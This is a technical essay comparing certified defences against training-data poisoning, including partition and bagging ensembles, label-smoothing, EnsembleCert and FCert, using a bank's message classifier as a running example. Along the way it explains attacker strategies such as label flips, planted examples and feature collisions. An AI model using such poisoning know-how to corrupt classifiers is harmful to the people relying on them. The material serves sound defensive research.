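| Traffic signs | 400 | not reported | not reported | 95.80% | 176 |

On CIFAR-10, adding shards lowers DPA's median and raises SS-DPA's. At 250 shards, the average voter classifies 35% of test images correctly when trained from scratch and 86% when trained on SimCLR features. A head can need very little data. On the traffic signs with 400 shards, a voter has about 98 labelled images for 43 classes, yet it is right 84% of the time. On MNIST with 1,200 shards, pretraining raises the average voter's accuracy only from 77% to 81%, perhaps because a small network can already learn handwritten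 digits from a few examples.

SS-DPA's medians are at or near their maximum, half the number of shards, except with 1,000 shards on CIFAR-10, 400 on the traffic signs and both settings on MNIST. Where a median is at the maximum, only more shards could raise it. Three medians, the two of 25 with 50 shards and the one of 50 with 100, are one higher than the formula allows for any class but the first on the list. Levine and Feizi may have reported the first attack size at which certified accuracy drops below half, in which case every median in the table is one too high.

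They also tested the smallest possible shards on telling the digit 1 from the digit 7. They sorted the 13,007 training images into two clusters without using labels, and gave each voter a single labelled image. If that image is a 1, the voter calls everything in its cluster a 1 and everything in the other cluster a 7. The ensemble is right on 95.5% of test images, and each of those answers withstands 5,952 flipped labels, or 45.8% of the training set.

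The frozen features already separate the two classes almost completely, so the labels only determine which cluster belongs to which class. The radius is less than half the training set because some images fall in the wrong cluster. The formula implies that about 550 voters swapped the two clusters' labels. Few real tasks separate this cleanly, and one label per voter would not be enough for a task with more than two classes.

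### Why the two sets of medians answer different threats

The bank worries about a contractor mislabeling messages and a scammer posting new ones on the forum. SS-DPA protects against the contractor, but its certified radius against the scammer is zero because the scammer's messages would help train the shared backbone.

Ordinary DPA protects against both label flips and planted images. Levine and Feizi's hash ignores labels, so DPA's median certificate of 9 on CIFAR-10 also holds for 9 label flips. That 9 should therefore be compared with 392 if the attacker can only flip labels, and with 0 if he can plant images.

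A backbone that someone else trained before the bank collected its messages removes this conflict. The bank could then assign messages to shards by a hash and certify the heads against planted messages as well as changed labels. But it could not count on matching SS-DPA's figures, because Levine and Feizi's backbones were trained on the same photographs that the heads had to classify, whereas a public backbone was probably trained on few messages like the bank's. A public backbone is usually trained on far more data overall, though, so its features could be better or worse for the task.

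### Bagging on a network trained elsewhere

Jia and colleagues used Inception-v3, pretrained on ImageNet, as the backbone for 1,000 voters, each trained on a random subsample of 100 CIFAR-10 images. Their certificate covers inserted, deleted and altered images as well as flipped labels, so their method is closer to the bank's problem than SS-DPA is. They assume that nobody poisoned Inception-v3.

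They plot the gain in certified accuracy but give no figures for it in the text. By their formula, smaller subsamples can certify a prediction against more poisoned examples. If all 1,000 voters agree, subsamples of 500 images, their default for training from scratch on CIFAR-10, certify against about 65 poisoned examples, and subsamples of 100 certify against about 330. A small network can't learn ten classes of photographs well from 100 examples, so the higher limit is useful only with good features.

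CIFAR-10 is a favourable test for this backbone. ImageNet contains many photographs of dogs, cats, birds, ships and trucks, which are also CIFAR-10 classes, and Inception-v3 learned from their labels. The ensemble would probably keep some of its accuracy even if the voters had no CIFAR-10 data.

With bagging, the bank could fit its heads as usual, with shuffled data and random starting weights. It would still have to compute each message's features from that message alone.

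### Smoothing the labels of one linear classifier

Before SS-DPA, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) gave a certificate for linear classifiers on fixed features that doesn't require splitting the data. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an input many times and returns the most common answer. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* applies the noise to the training labels, flipping each one with a small probability *q*. For every possible pattern of flips, the classifier would be refit and used to classify the test input. The smoothed prediction is the answer with the highest total probability over all these patterns.

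The attacker's flips then have to compete with random ones. Write *p* for the probability of the winning answer in a two-class task. The prediction provably survives up to

*r* = ⌊ ln(4*p*(1 − *p*)) / (2(1 − 2*q*) ln(*q*/(1 − *q*))) ⌋

label flips, for *q* below one half.

With *q* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.999, this gives a radius of one flip. To certify ten flips, the losing answer's probability would have to be about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ or lower. Establishing that by sampling is infeasible because it would take far more than 10¹⁵ retrained classifiers.

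Rosenfeld and colleagues get round this with the same closed form that makes ridge regression deterministic. The score of a ridge classifier for a test input is a weighted sum of the training labels,

score = α₁*y₁* + α₂*y₂* + … + α*ₙyₙ*,

where the weights α depend on the features and not on the labels. Each label is 0 or 1, and the classifier answers 1 if the score is at least one half. Flipping labels at random only changes which terms enter the sum. The Chernoff inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random quantities, then limits the probability that the score lands on the wrong side of one half. The certificate involves no sampling and holds with certainty.

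The method worked best on good features. In one test, Rosenfeld and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet with all dogs and fish removed, then used its features and 1,800 labelled photographs to train a classifier to tell dogs from fish. An attacker could change more than 99% of an undefended classifier's test predictions by flipping at most 23 training labels for each. The smoothed classifier provably got 81.3% of the test images right with up to 23 labels flipped. This test resembles the bank's situation because the backbone had not been trained on either class.

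Rosenfeld and colleagues also classified 25,000 film reviews as positive or negative, using the average of the pretrained vectors for all the words in a review as its features. Accuracy without an attack was about 79%. They describe these features as noisier than image features, since most words in a review have nothing to do with whether the writer liked the film. A modern language model's features should be much better, but Rosenfeld and colleagues didn't test them.

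On CIFAR-10, the smoothed classifier, using SimCLR features reduced to 128 dimensions, kept 50% certified accuracy up to 175 label flips, compared with 392 for SS-DPA. The gap was wider on MNIST, at fewer than 200 flips compared with 645, but SS-DPA also had better features there. Rosenfeld and colleagues used a simple decomposition of the pixels for the ten-digit task, and Levine and Feizi report that the smoothed classifier's accuracy without an attack was below 60%.

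Some of the difference on CIFAR-10 may come from the formula above, which isn't tight. Rosenfeld and colleagues derive a bound that takes more computation but certifies roughly twice as many flips for the same *p*. If their CIFAR-10 result used the simple formula, as their main algorithm does, and the doubling carried over to ten classes, smoothing would reach about 350 flips and the two methods would be nearly equal.

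Smoothing does much worse when the attacker can also alter the training images. Jia and colleagues extended it to that case by adding noise to the pixels as well as the labels. A handwritten digit has 784 pixels and one label, so a certificate against a single poisoned example has to cover changes to all 785 values. On the 1-versus-7 task with 50 poisoned examples, this version certified 0% of test images, while bagging certified 96.95%.

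Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that their label certificate also covers attacks that subtly alter an image without changing its label. They reason that making an image's features disagree with its label amounts to changing the label. Their theorem doesn't cover such attacks, because its proof treats the weights α on the labels as fixed. These weights are computed from the features, so altering one image changes the weights on every label.

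### Newer encoders

No published experiment appears to run DPA or bagging with linear probes on CLIP, DINOv2 or a later backbone over a full dataset. CLIP, trained on image-caption pairs, and DINOv2, trained on a very large set of unlabeled images, would be natural choices for this design, but both came out after Levine and Feizi's and Jia and colleagues' experiments.

The closest recent results each cover only part of this setting. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) covers all of MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it reuses Levine and Feizi's RotNet and SimCLR features to get tighter certificates against label flips. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) uses DPA as a baseline on models like CLIP, but only for few-shot classification. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural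 Language Generation* builds partition ensembles from a recent language model, but for text generation. A separate line of work, which includes *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2020), studies classifiers that need no trained heads.

On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 shards of 50 images, even a perfect encoder could raise the median radius only from 392 to about 500. A larger radius needs more, smaller shards, but with 2,500 shards of 20 images, about 12% of voters would have no example of a given class. If all the other voters were right, the radius for an input of that class would be about 950 when the 12% all chose the same wrong class, and about 1,080 when they split evenly over the nine wrong classes.

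If the encoder was trained on other data, such a radius would cover planted images as well as flipped labels, and it would be about a hundred times the radius of 9 that DPA reached when training from scratch. The ensemble would also have to beat CLIP's zero-shot accuracy, since CLIP can classify CIFAR-10 images without using the CIFAR-10 training set.

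## Larger certificates from the same shards

DPA's certificate pessimistically assumes that one poisoned example can make a voter cast any vote the attacker likes. It also leaves some of the votes unused. When the bank's voters split 34 for fraud, 10 for legitimate and 6 for needs review, the radius of 12 depends only on the first two counts.

Later methods obtain larger certificates from the same data. Finite Aggregation trains voters on overlapping shards, which limits the combinations of voters an attacker can affect. Run-Off Election adds a second vote between the two leading classes. EnsembleCert calculates how many flipped labels each voter withstands, instead of assuming that one poisoned example can change its vote. It covers only attacks on labels.

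### Finite Aggregation

Suppose the bank splits its 10,000 messages into 200 parts of about 50 messages instead of 50 shards of 200. A fixed rule copies each part to four of 200 voters, so each voter trains on four parts, or about 200 messages. One planted message reaches four of the 200 voters, or 2%, the same share as one voter out of 50.

The certificate is larger because it accounts for which voters share a part. Under DPA, the attacker can corrupt the winning class's voters one at a time. Here the attacker must corrupt voters in fixed groups of four, and some groups include voters that did not vote for the winning class, so the attacker wastes part of the attack on them.

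Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a cat. In their example of Finite Aggregation, each part is used to train two voters, which always disagree with each other.

| Method | Votes before the attack | Worst result after one poisoned example |
|---|---|---|
| DPA, 6 voters | cat 3, dog 1, deer 1, bird 1 | cat 2, dog 2: a tie |
| Finite Aggregation, 12 voters | cat 6, dog 2, deer 2, bird 2 | cat 5, dog 4: cat still wins |

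The certificate depends on how far each part, if poisoned, could reduce the winner's lead over a rival class. Each voter trained on the part adds 2 to the reduction if it votes for the winner, 1 if it votes for a third class and 0 if it already votes for the rival. DPA's formula would count 2 for every voter trained on a poisoned part. The prediction withstands *r* poisoned examples if, for every rival, the *r* largest reductions add up to no more than the lead, or the lead minus one if the rival would win a tie.

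If all 200 of the bank's voters agree, every planted message reduces the lead by 8, so the radius is at most 200/8 = 25, the same as with 50 disjoint shards. Finite Aggregation therefore can't raise the maximum radius above half the number of shards, but it helps on inputs where the voters disagree.

On CIFAR-10, with each voter trained on 1/50 of the data and each part of the data given to 32 voters, the finer certificate gave 38% of test images a larger radius than DPA's formula gave for the same voters. Those images gained 1.2 poisoned examples on average. On MNIST, with each voter trained on 1/1,200 of the data and each part again given to 32 voters, 58% of images gained, by 17.9 on average. Accuracy without an attack barely changed, but the defender has to train and run 32 times as many voters. That takes a lot of compute for whole networks and much less for linear heads on stored features.

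### Run-Off Election

A classifier computes a score for every class, so a voter that picks "needs review" still rates the message as more likely fraud or more likely legitimate. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses these scores in a second round. The ordinary vote picks the two leading classes, and then every voter chooses whichever of those two it scores higher. The method needs no extra training.

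Suppose five of the bank's six "needs review" voters score fraud above legitimate. Fraud then wins the run-off 39 to 11 instead of 34 to 10, and an attacker has to convert 15 voters instead of 13 to make "legitimate" win.

The certificate also has to cover less direct attacks. The attacker could eliminate fraud in the first round by pushing both other classes past it, or get "needs review" into the run-off in place of "legitimate" and make it win there. Suppose four of the ten "legitimate" voters score "needs review" above fraud, so that fraud would win that run-off by 40 to 10.

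| How the attacker removes "fraud" | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|
| "Legitimate" wins the run-off | 15 |
| "Needs review" reaches the run-off (3) and wins it (16) | at least 16 |
| Both rivals overtake "fraud" in the first round | 18 |

The smallest successful attack takes 15 poisoned examples, so the certified radius is 14, two more than before. In the last row, the attacker has to divide his effort between two rival labels. Fraud leads "legitimate" by 24 votes and "needs review" by 28, and wins ties, so the attacker must close gaps of 25 and 29. Each converted voter closes one gap by 2 and the other by 1, for a total of 3, so the attacker needs (25 + 29)/3 = 18 converted voters. Rezaei and colleagues handle the general case with dynamic programming, which builds up the answer from smaller gaps.

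The table below gives certified accuracy with voters trained from scratch. Finite Aggregation copies each part to 16 voters here, so it takes about 16 times as much compute to train as DPA.

| Dataset | Poisoned examples | DPA | Finite Aggregation | DPA with run-off | Finite Aggregation with run-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,200 shards | 300 | 77.1% | 78.9% | 79.4% | 80.3% |
| MNIST, 1,200 shards | 500 | 32.4% | 32.0% | 37.2% | 36.8% |
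| CIFAR-10, 50 shards | 10 | 46.4% | 48.9% | 49.1% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 shards | 20 | 19.4% | 19.9% | 21.3% | 22.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 250 shards | 40 | 19.0% | 22.0% | 23.2% | 26.4% |
| Traffic signs, 100 shards | 20 | 22.8% | 26.0% | 26.9% | 28.9% |

The run-off adds two to five points to DPA in these rows, for almost no extra computation. It can slightly reduce accuracy when there is little or no poison, because it includes voters that got the image wrong in the first round.

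Rezaei and colleagues also report gains of up to 27 points over Finite Aggregation. Most of that comes from better voters rather than the run-off. For each shard, they trained 32 copies of the network with different random seeds and averaged their scores. On CIFAR-10 with 50 shards and 20 poisoned examples, this "boosted" DPA certified 46.95% of images without a run-off and 47.61% with one, against 19.93% for Finite Aggregation.

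Even the boosting result is puzzling. With 16 copies per shard, boosted DPA certified only 25.97%, and on the traffic signs, doubling from 16 to 32 copies added less than a percentage point. A ridge head would gain nothing from boosting because it has no random seed.

Both methods have less room to improve the certificate when the frozen features are good. Levine and Feizi's linear heads on CIFAR-10 already had a median radius near the maximum with 250 shards, since most voters agreed on most images. When all voters agree, the run-off has no votes for other classes to reassign, and its radius is also capped at half the number of shards. The run-off has no effect on a two-class task.

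### EnsembleCert: counting the flips each voter withstands

A certificate can exceed that cap only if it shows that some voters withstand more than one poisoned example. EnsembleCert does this for label flips (Mohgaonkar, Gosch et al., *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, ICLR 2026). It is a white-box certificate, meaning it uses the voters' internal workings as well as their votes.

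The method starts from a table of flip counts, where ρ(*i*, *c*) is the smallest number of label flips in shard *i* that would make voter *i* choose class *c*. The count is 0 for the class the voter already chooses. DPA in effect sets every other count to 1.

An attacker who wants class *c′* to win has to choose a new vote for each voter at the lowest total cost. Let *v*(*i*, *c*) be 1 if voter *i* votes for class *c* after the attack and 0 otherwise. He solves the following integer program, an optimisation over whole numbers:

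minimise Σ*ᵢ* Σ*_c* ρ(*i*, *c*) · *v*(*i*, *c*)

subject to two conditions:

- Each voter casts exactly one vote.
- Class *c′* beats every other class, with ties going to the smaller index.

The defender solves this for every class other than the current winner. The smallest answer is the number of flips needed to change the prediction, and the certified radius is one less than that.

Checking every possible outcome is infeasible even for the bank, since 50 voters and three classes allow about 7 × 10²³ combinations of votes. Mohgaonkar and colleagues simplify the problem by requiring only that *c′* overtake the current winner, not that it beat every other class. This doesn't change the smallest answer over all classes. If the smallest attack that lifts *c′* past the winner leaves some other class on top, then the same attack makes that other class win, and the defender will find it when searching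 over that class.

What remains is a multiple-choice knapsack problem, in which one has to pick exactly one item from each of several groups. Each voter is a group, and the items are the votes it could cast:

| Voter's current choice | Possible votes after the attack | How far the winner's lead over *c′* shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| The winner | the winner; the cheapest other class; *c′* | 0; 1; 2 |
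| A third class | the same class; *c′* | 0; 1 |
| *c′* | *c′* | 0 |

A defender can solve this by going through the voters in turn and recording the fewest flips that achieve each possible reduction in the lead. The lead is at most the number of voters *k*, so the computation for each class grows only with *k*².

Here is a small case with three of the bank's voters, where fraud again wins ties.

| Voter | Current vote | Flips to make it vote "fraud" | Flips to make it vote "legitimate" | Flips to make it vote "needs review" |
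|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fraud | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| B | fraud | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| C | needs review | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Fraud wins by two votes to one. DPA certifies nothing, because it assumes that a single flip could move B to "needs review", when that move takes six.

An attack that uses fewer flips goes through "legitimate", a class that has no votes yet. Four flips move A to "legitimate" and one flip moves C, so "legitimate" beats fraud by two votes to one. No combination of fewer than five flips changes the prediction, so the certified radius is 4. The method needs counts for every voter and every class because a defender who looked only at the winner's supporters and the runner-up would have certified five flips, one too many.

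### ScaLabelCert: finding the flip counts

EnsembleCert can use flip counts from any source that never overestimates them. Its main source is ScaLabelCert, which handles neural networks with infinitely wide layers. Such a network is easier to analyse than an ordinary one because training it is equivalent to fitting a kernel method, a classifier that compares each new input with the training examples through a fixed similarity score.

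That score is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For two inputs, it is the dot product of the network's gradients with respect to its weights, averaged over random starting weights. A large value means that a training step on one input would also move the network's output on the other.

One version uses a support vector machine (SVM), which gives each training example a weight between 0 and a limit *C*. Let *Q*(*i*, *j*) be the similarity between examples *i* and *j*. If

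max*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* |*Q*(*i*, *j*)| ≤ 1/*C*,

then increasing any weight always improves the SVM's objective, or at least never worsens it, so every weight ends up at *C* whatever the labels are. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, the prediction for a test input *t* is then just the sign of Σ*ᵢ yᵢ Q*(*i*, *t*). It is a weighted vote of the training labels, and flipping a label reverses the sign of its term.

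Suppose five training messages contribute 4, 3, 2, 1 and −1 towards "fraud", a total of 9. Flipping the label of the message with the largest contribution lowers the total to 1, and flipping the next largest lowers it to −5, so changing the answer takes at least two flips. Computing the exact minimum number of flips takes only a sort and a running sum.

The other version is kernel regression, a form of ridge regression that uses the similarity scores, again with a penalty λ. The same procedure works with (*Q* + λ*I*)⁻¹ *Q*(·, *t*) in place of the similarities to the test input. As in Rosenfeld and colleagues' smoothed classifier, these weights don't depend on the labels.

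With more than two classes, the counts are not quite exact, because finding the fewest flips that make a voter choose a particular class is NP-hard (no efficient general method is known). ScaLabelCert instead computes a lower bound, the fewest flips that make the class overtake the voter's current choice, and an upper bound, the number of flips a greedy search uses to make the class win. The lower bounds give a valid certificate for the ensemble, and in the published results the certificates from the two bounds are nearly the same. For a single model with no shards, the count for changing the prediction to any other class is exact.

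The certificates take far longer to compute than DPA's. On CIFAR-10, certifying a test image took about 5 seconds with 50 shards and just under 2 minutes with 500. On MNIST, it took from 8 seconds to about 4 minutes.

### Ten shards against a thousand

Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested EnsembleCert on the same frozen features as Levine and Feizi (SimCLR for CIFAR-10 and RotNet for MNIST). With strongly regularised kernel regression, a few large shards did better than many small ones.

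| Dataset | Penalty λ | Few shards | Median flips certified | Many shards | Median flips certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10 | 219 | 1,000 | 173 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 12 | 356 | 1,200 | 82 |

A black-box certificate for 10 shards can certify at most 5 flips. The paper's headline claim, that EnsembleCert can certify up to 26.5% more flips with a hundredth of the shards, comes from the CIFAR-10 row. The paper presents this as a challenge to the view that strong certificates need heavy partitioning.

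But both rows compare an ensemble with another ensemble of the same strongly regularised heads. Levine and Feizi's SS-DPA, with ordinary heads on the same features, had a median of 392 flips on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 shards and 485 on MNIST with 1,200, both higher than EnsembleCert's best results in the table. The gap is probably wider than these figures show, because EnsembleCert's medians cover only the test images the ensemble classified correctly, while SS-DPA's cover all of them.

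The fixed penalty also puts small shards at a disadvantage. The effect of the data on a regression grows with the number of examples, so a λ of 100 restrains a voter with 50 images much more than one with 5,000. A fairer comparison would choose λ separately for each number of shards. When Mohgaonkar and colleagues lowered λ to 0.01 on CIFAR-10, the trend reversed, and the median rose almost in proportion to the number of shards. The reversal occurred between λ = 1 and λ = 5.

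The small penalty makes each voter fragile, so one flip often does change its vote, which is close to what DPA assumes. For the same reason, the white-box certificate converges on the black-box one as shards shrink. With the SVM, the median on CIFAR-10 stayed roughly constant as the number of shards grew, until the two certificates met. On MNIST, it fell sharply at first and then levelled off.

The results show that heads that already resist label flips don't need heavy sharding, but they leave open whether a few shards give the largest certificate available on these features.

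Strong regularisation can also reduce accuracy, and a median over correctly classified images does not reflect this loss. Mohgaonkar and colleagues varied the SVM's *C* on CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy remained competitive at values small enough for their method. On MNIST, their method allowed *C* up to around 100, which hardly restricts the choice.

### Does partitioning help at all?

ScaLabelCert can also certify a single model trained on all the data, and in the tests this model certified much more than an ensemble of ScaLabelCert models did. On CIFAR-10, the single SVM still had some certified accuracy at up to 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the training set, whereas SS-DPA with 1,000 shards can certify nothing beyond 500. In distinguishing the digits 1 and 7 with kernel regression, the single model's certified accuracy was close to 80% at the point where the best ensemble, with 10 shards,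 had fallen to zero. A smoothed linear classifier like that of Rosenfeld and colleagues also did better alone than in an ensemble.

The reason resembles gerrymandering, in which a party wins an election with a minority of votes by narrowly winning many districts. Suppose an attacker can change the answer of a single head trained on all the bank's messages, on some input, by flipping the most influential 4% of labels. If every shard resembles the whole dataset, flipping the most influential 4% of a shard's labels also changes that voter's answer. The attacker has to change only half of the voters, plus one to break the tie, and can leave the other shards alone.

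| Shards | Messages per voter | Flips to change one voter | Voters to change | Flips to change the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 400 | 1 | 400 |
| 50 | 200 | 8 | 26 | 208 |
| 400 | 25 | 1 | 201 | 201 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 501 | 501 |

The ensemble of 50 withstands about half as many flips as the single head. Sharding helps only in the last row, because an attacker must flip at least one whole label, not 0.4 of one, to change each vote. This table assumes that the voters are unanimous, which is doubtful when each was trained on only ten messages.

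An ensemble with *m* examples per voter can withstand flips in at most 1/(2*m*) of the data under the black-box certificate. As a rough rule, then, sharding improves on a single head if that head changes its answer after a smaller share of flips. With 50 images per voter, as in SS-DPA's largest CIFAR-10 ensemble, the threshold is 1%, or 500 labels. Levine and Feizi's voters for the digits 1 and 7 had only one label each, so gerrymandering gave an attacker no advantage, and the ensemble withstood flips in 45.8% of the training set.

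The bank could test this directly with a ridge head. For a test message with feature row *h*, the weights on the training labels are

α = *h*(*X*ᵀ*X* + λ*I*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ,

where *X* now holds the features of all 10,000 messages. With 1,000 features, the matrix to invert is 1,000 by 1,000. To find the flips that would make "legitimate" overtake "fraud", the bank would calculate how far relabelling each message could close the gap between their scores, sort these amounts and add them up from the largest until they exceed the gap. It would repeat this for "needs review" and take the smaller count. One head would give the exact radius against label flips, with no shards and no votes.

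### Finite networks and planted messages

ScaLabelCert's proof is exact only for an infinitely wide network. With high probability, the output of a real network whose narrowest layer has *w* units differs from the SVM's by an amount on the order of ln(*w*)/√*w*. This difference shrinks slowly. Ignoring the unknown constant, it is about 0.22 for a thousand units and 0.014 for a million. A certificate computed from the NTK is therefore approximate for a finite network, and a defender who needs a proof should deploy the kernel method itself.

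This objection mostly doesn't apply to linear heads. The network that Mohgaonkar and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 has one hidden layer and no nonlinear activation. Its NTK is the dot product of the frozen features, apart from scaling and possible constants for bias terms, so kernel regression with it amounts to ridge regression on those features. The bank could train exactly that head on an ordinary computer.

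Mohgaonkar and colleagues also tested EnsembleCert on ensembles of finite linear classifiers for CIFAR-10. This time they got the flip counts from the method in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, which tracks the range of weights that training could produce under every allowed attack. This method can prove only that a voter's prediction survives a given number of flips. They therefore raised that number until the proof failed and used the result as the count for every class, which keeps the certificate valid but can understate robustness. Certified accuracy was still substantially higher than with the black-box certificate. Because the calculation was very slow, they tried only a small number of shards, so the test doesn't show how a few shards compare with a thousand.

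The more serious limit for the bank is that all of these counts cover only label flips, so they could protect it against the contractor but not the scammer. A planted message changes the weight α on every other label, so the sorting argument fails. Mohgaonkar and colleagues suggest that EnsembleCert could also combine counts for attackers who slightly alter the features of training examples, but they describe efficient per-voter certificates for such attacks as an open problem. Finite Aggregation and Run-Off Election fully cover planted examples, but their gains are smaller.

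If the bank's hash ignores labels, DPA's radius of 12 for the vote of 34, 10 and 6 covers any mixture of planted messages and flipped labels. EnsembleCert would probably certify more flipped labels for the same vote if the voters were well-regularised ridge heads, but that larger radius would not hold if the scammer had also planted messages.

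## Few-shot classifiers: voting against robust distances

Sharding needs plenty of labelled data. Suppose the bank launches an app and wants to sort messages about it into five topics, with only ten labelled messages per topic. A task with *C* classes and *K* labelled examples per class is called *C*-way-*K*-shot, so this one is 5-way-10-shot, and its 50 labelled messages are the support examples.

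Two classifiers are standard for tasks like this. The prototype classifier picks the class whose average feature vector, or prototype, is nearest to the message's feature vector. The linear probe is trained on all 50 feature vectors. Neither comes with a guarantee against poisoning. One planted example with extreme features can move a prototype as far as the attacker likes.

The bank could read all 50 messages, but inspection doesn't always help. In a feature-collision attack on images, the attacker adds a tiny perturbation to a correctly labelled picture so that the backbone gives it nearly the same features as the picture he wants misclassified. The label is correct and the change is invisible, but the classifier learns to associate those features with the wrong class.

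### Fifty examples in shards

If a hash assigns each of a class's ten examples to one of *k* shards, a given shard has no example of that class with probability (1 − 1/*k*)¹⁰.

| Shards | Examples per shard | Largest radius | Shard misses a given class | Shard misses at least one of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 11% | 43% |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 35% | 88% |
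| 25 | 2 | 12 | 66% | 99.6% |
| 50 | 1 | 25 | 82% | 99.98% |

The radii in the last two rows can't be achieved. A voter with one example gives every message that example's label, so 50 such voters would cast the same votes on every message. Ten shards is the largest number that gives each voter an average of at least one example per class. Even then, only about 6.5 of the ten voters have an example of any given class. If seven vote correctly and the other three agree on one wrong topic, the radius is 2.

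In the few-shot setting, the user decides how many examples each class gets, so an attacker replaces examples instead of adding them. When a content hash assigns examples to shards, one replacement can change two shards, so a radius of 5 covers only two replacements.

The bank can avoid both problems by numbering the examples of each topic from 1 to 10 and giving shard *i* the *i*th example of every topic. Every shard then contains every class, and a replacement keeps the original example's number, so it affects only one voter. Numbering was unsafe for the bank's 10,000 messages, but it works here because the number of examples is fixed. The vote can then certify against at most five replacements, or four if the predicted class loses ties.

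Bagging has a similar difficulty. If each voter draws five of the 50 examples at random with replacement, it misses a given class 33% of the time. A unanimous vote would withstand six replacements by the formula of Jia and colleagues, but a voter can't predict a class it has no examples of, so at most 67% of the votes can be correct. Even with infinitely many voters, the radius is then at most 3 if the wrong votes split evenly over the four other classes, and at most 1 if they all go to the same class.

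A third option does without voters that need training. The *k*-nearest-neighbour classifier (k-NN) finds the *k* support examples closest to the input and lets each vote for its own label. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* proves that this vote has a certificate like DPA's. One replaced example can remove at most one neighbour from the vote and add at most one, so it shrinks the winner's lead by at most two. With *s*₁ votes for the winner and *s*₂ for the runner-up, the prediction withstands

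⌈(*s*₁ − *s*₂ + *t*) / 2⌉ − 1

replacements, where *t* is 1 if the winner takes ties and 0 otherwise. If the ten nearest messages are exactly the ten from the right topic, that is four, or five with the tie.

### How FCert certifies a distance

Wang, Zou and Jia (2024), in *FCert*, drop the vote and make the distances themselves robust. Their classifier works in four steps:

1. Compute the distance from the test input's features to the features of each support example.
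2. Within each class, sort the *K* distances from smallest to largest.
3. Discard the *K′* smallest and the *K′* largest, and average the rest. This average is the class's robust distance.
4. Predict the class with the smallest robust distance.

*K′* can be at most ⌊(*K* − 1)/2⌋, which is FCert's default. With ten examples per class, FCert discards eight distances and averages the middle two, so the robust distance is the median.

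To certify a prediction, the defender works out how far an attacker could move each robust distance. Suppose he replaces *T* examples of one class. To push that class away from the test input, his best move is to take the *T* nearest examples and make them the farthest. The sorted list then shifts, and the average covers distances *T* places higher in the original order. To pull a class closer, he does the reverse and the average covers distances *T* places lower:

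highest possible distance = mean of *d*ᵢ for *i* from *K′* + 1 + *T* to *K* − *K′* + *T*

lowest possible distance = mean of *d*ᵢ for *i* from *K′* + 1 − *T* to *K* − *K′* − *T*

Both hold for *T* up to *K′*. With one more poisoned example, the attacker controls a distance that survives the trimming and can make it arbitrarily large. The prediction is safe if the highest possible distance for the predicted class is below the lowest possible distance for every other class.

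Suppose each topic has six support examples and *K′* = 2. A message's features lie at the following distances from the examples for "refund" and "login", and much farther from those for the other three topics.

| Topic | Sorted distances | Average of the middle two |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 | 3.5 |
| Login | 3, 5, 7, 8, 9, 11 | 7.5 |

FCert predicts "refund". The attacker wants to raise the first average and lower the second.

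| Poisoned examples in the topic | Highest possible "refund" | Lowest possible "login" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 |

The number of poisoned examples this certifies depends on how the attacker may spread them across classes. In the paper's Group Attack, he can poison *T* examples in total. He does best by poisoning only the predicted class and one rival, so the defender checks every way of dividing *T* between the two. For *T* = 2, the comparisons are 7 against 7.5, 5 against 6 and 3.5 against 4. "Refund" wins all three, so the certified size is 2.

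In an Individual Attack, the attacker can poison *T* examples in every class at once. With *T* = 1, "refund" wins with a distance of 5 against 6, but with *T* = 2 it loses with 7 against 4, so the certified size is 1. This covers five poisoned examples if they are in five different classes. The two sizes count different things, so it matters which one a paper reports.

Wang, Zou and Jia also show that the certificate is tight, meaning that an attacker with one more poisoned example than the certified size can change the answer or force a tie. DPA's certificate, which treats the voters as black boxes, has no comparable property for a particular kind of voter.

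The result of voting on the same distances can depend on how the examples are paired. If the bank gives each of six voters one "refund" and one "login" example, each voter picks the closer one. Pairing the two lists in order gives 1 against 3, 2 against 5 and so on, and "refund" wins 6 to 0. But if the same examples are dealt so that 4 is paired with 3, 6 with 5 and 8 with 7, the vote is a 3–3 tie and the radius is zero. FCert avoids this problem because it never pairs examples across classes.

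### What the comparisons found

Wang, Zou and Jia tested FCert on three image datasets. CUB200-2011 contains photographs of 200 bird species, CIFAR-FS is drawn from the small photographs of CIFAR-100, and tieredImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with 608 classes. They drew random classes from the test portions and used CLIP and DINOv2 as frozen backbones. They compared FCert with three other certified methods: DPA with *K* shards, bagging with 1,000 voters that each used *C* examples, and k-NN with *k* = *K*. The DPA and bagging voters were prototype classifiers.

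They report that FCert was about as accurate as the standard classifiers when there was no attack, and that it beat every other method under attack. This held for 5-way-5-shot, 10-way-10-shot and 15-way-15-shot tasks, for both attacks and both backbones. FCert also did best at classifying posts from 20 online newsgroups with text features from Google's PaLM-2 and OpenAI's interfaces, a setting closer to the bank's. The undefended prototype classifier and linear probe have no certificates, so the experimenters attacked them with feature collisions. FCert's guaranteed accuracy was higher than their accuracy under this one attack.

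They also attacked FCert on the bird photographs, with 15 classes, 15 examples per class and *K′* = 5. Accuracy was 98.0% without poison and 94.0% with four poisoned examples in every class, or 60 of the 225 examples. With six per class, one more than *K′*, it fell to 53.6%, and with eight it was zero. These accuracies were measured under one particular attack, so the certified accuracy can only be the same or lower.

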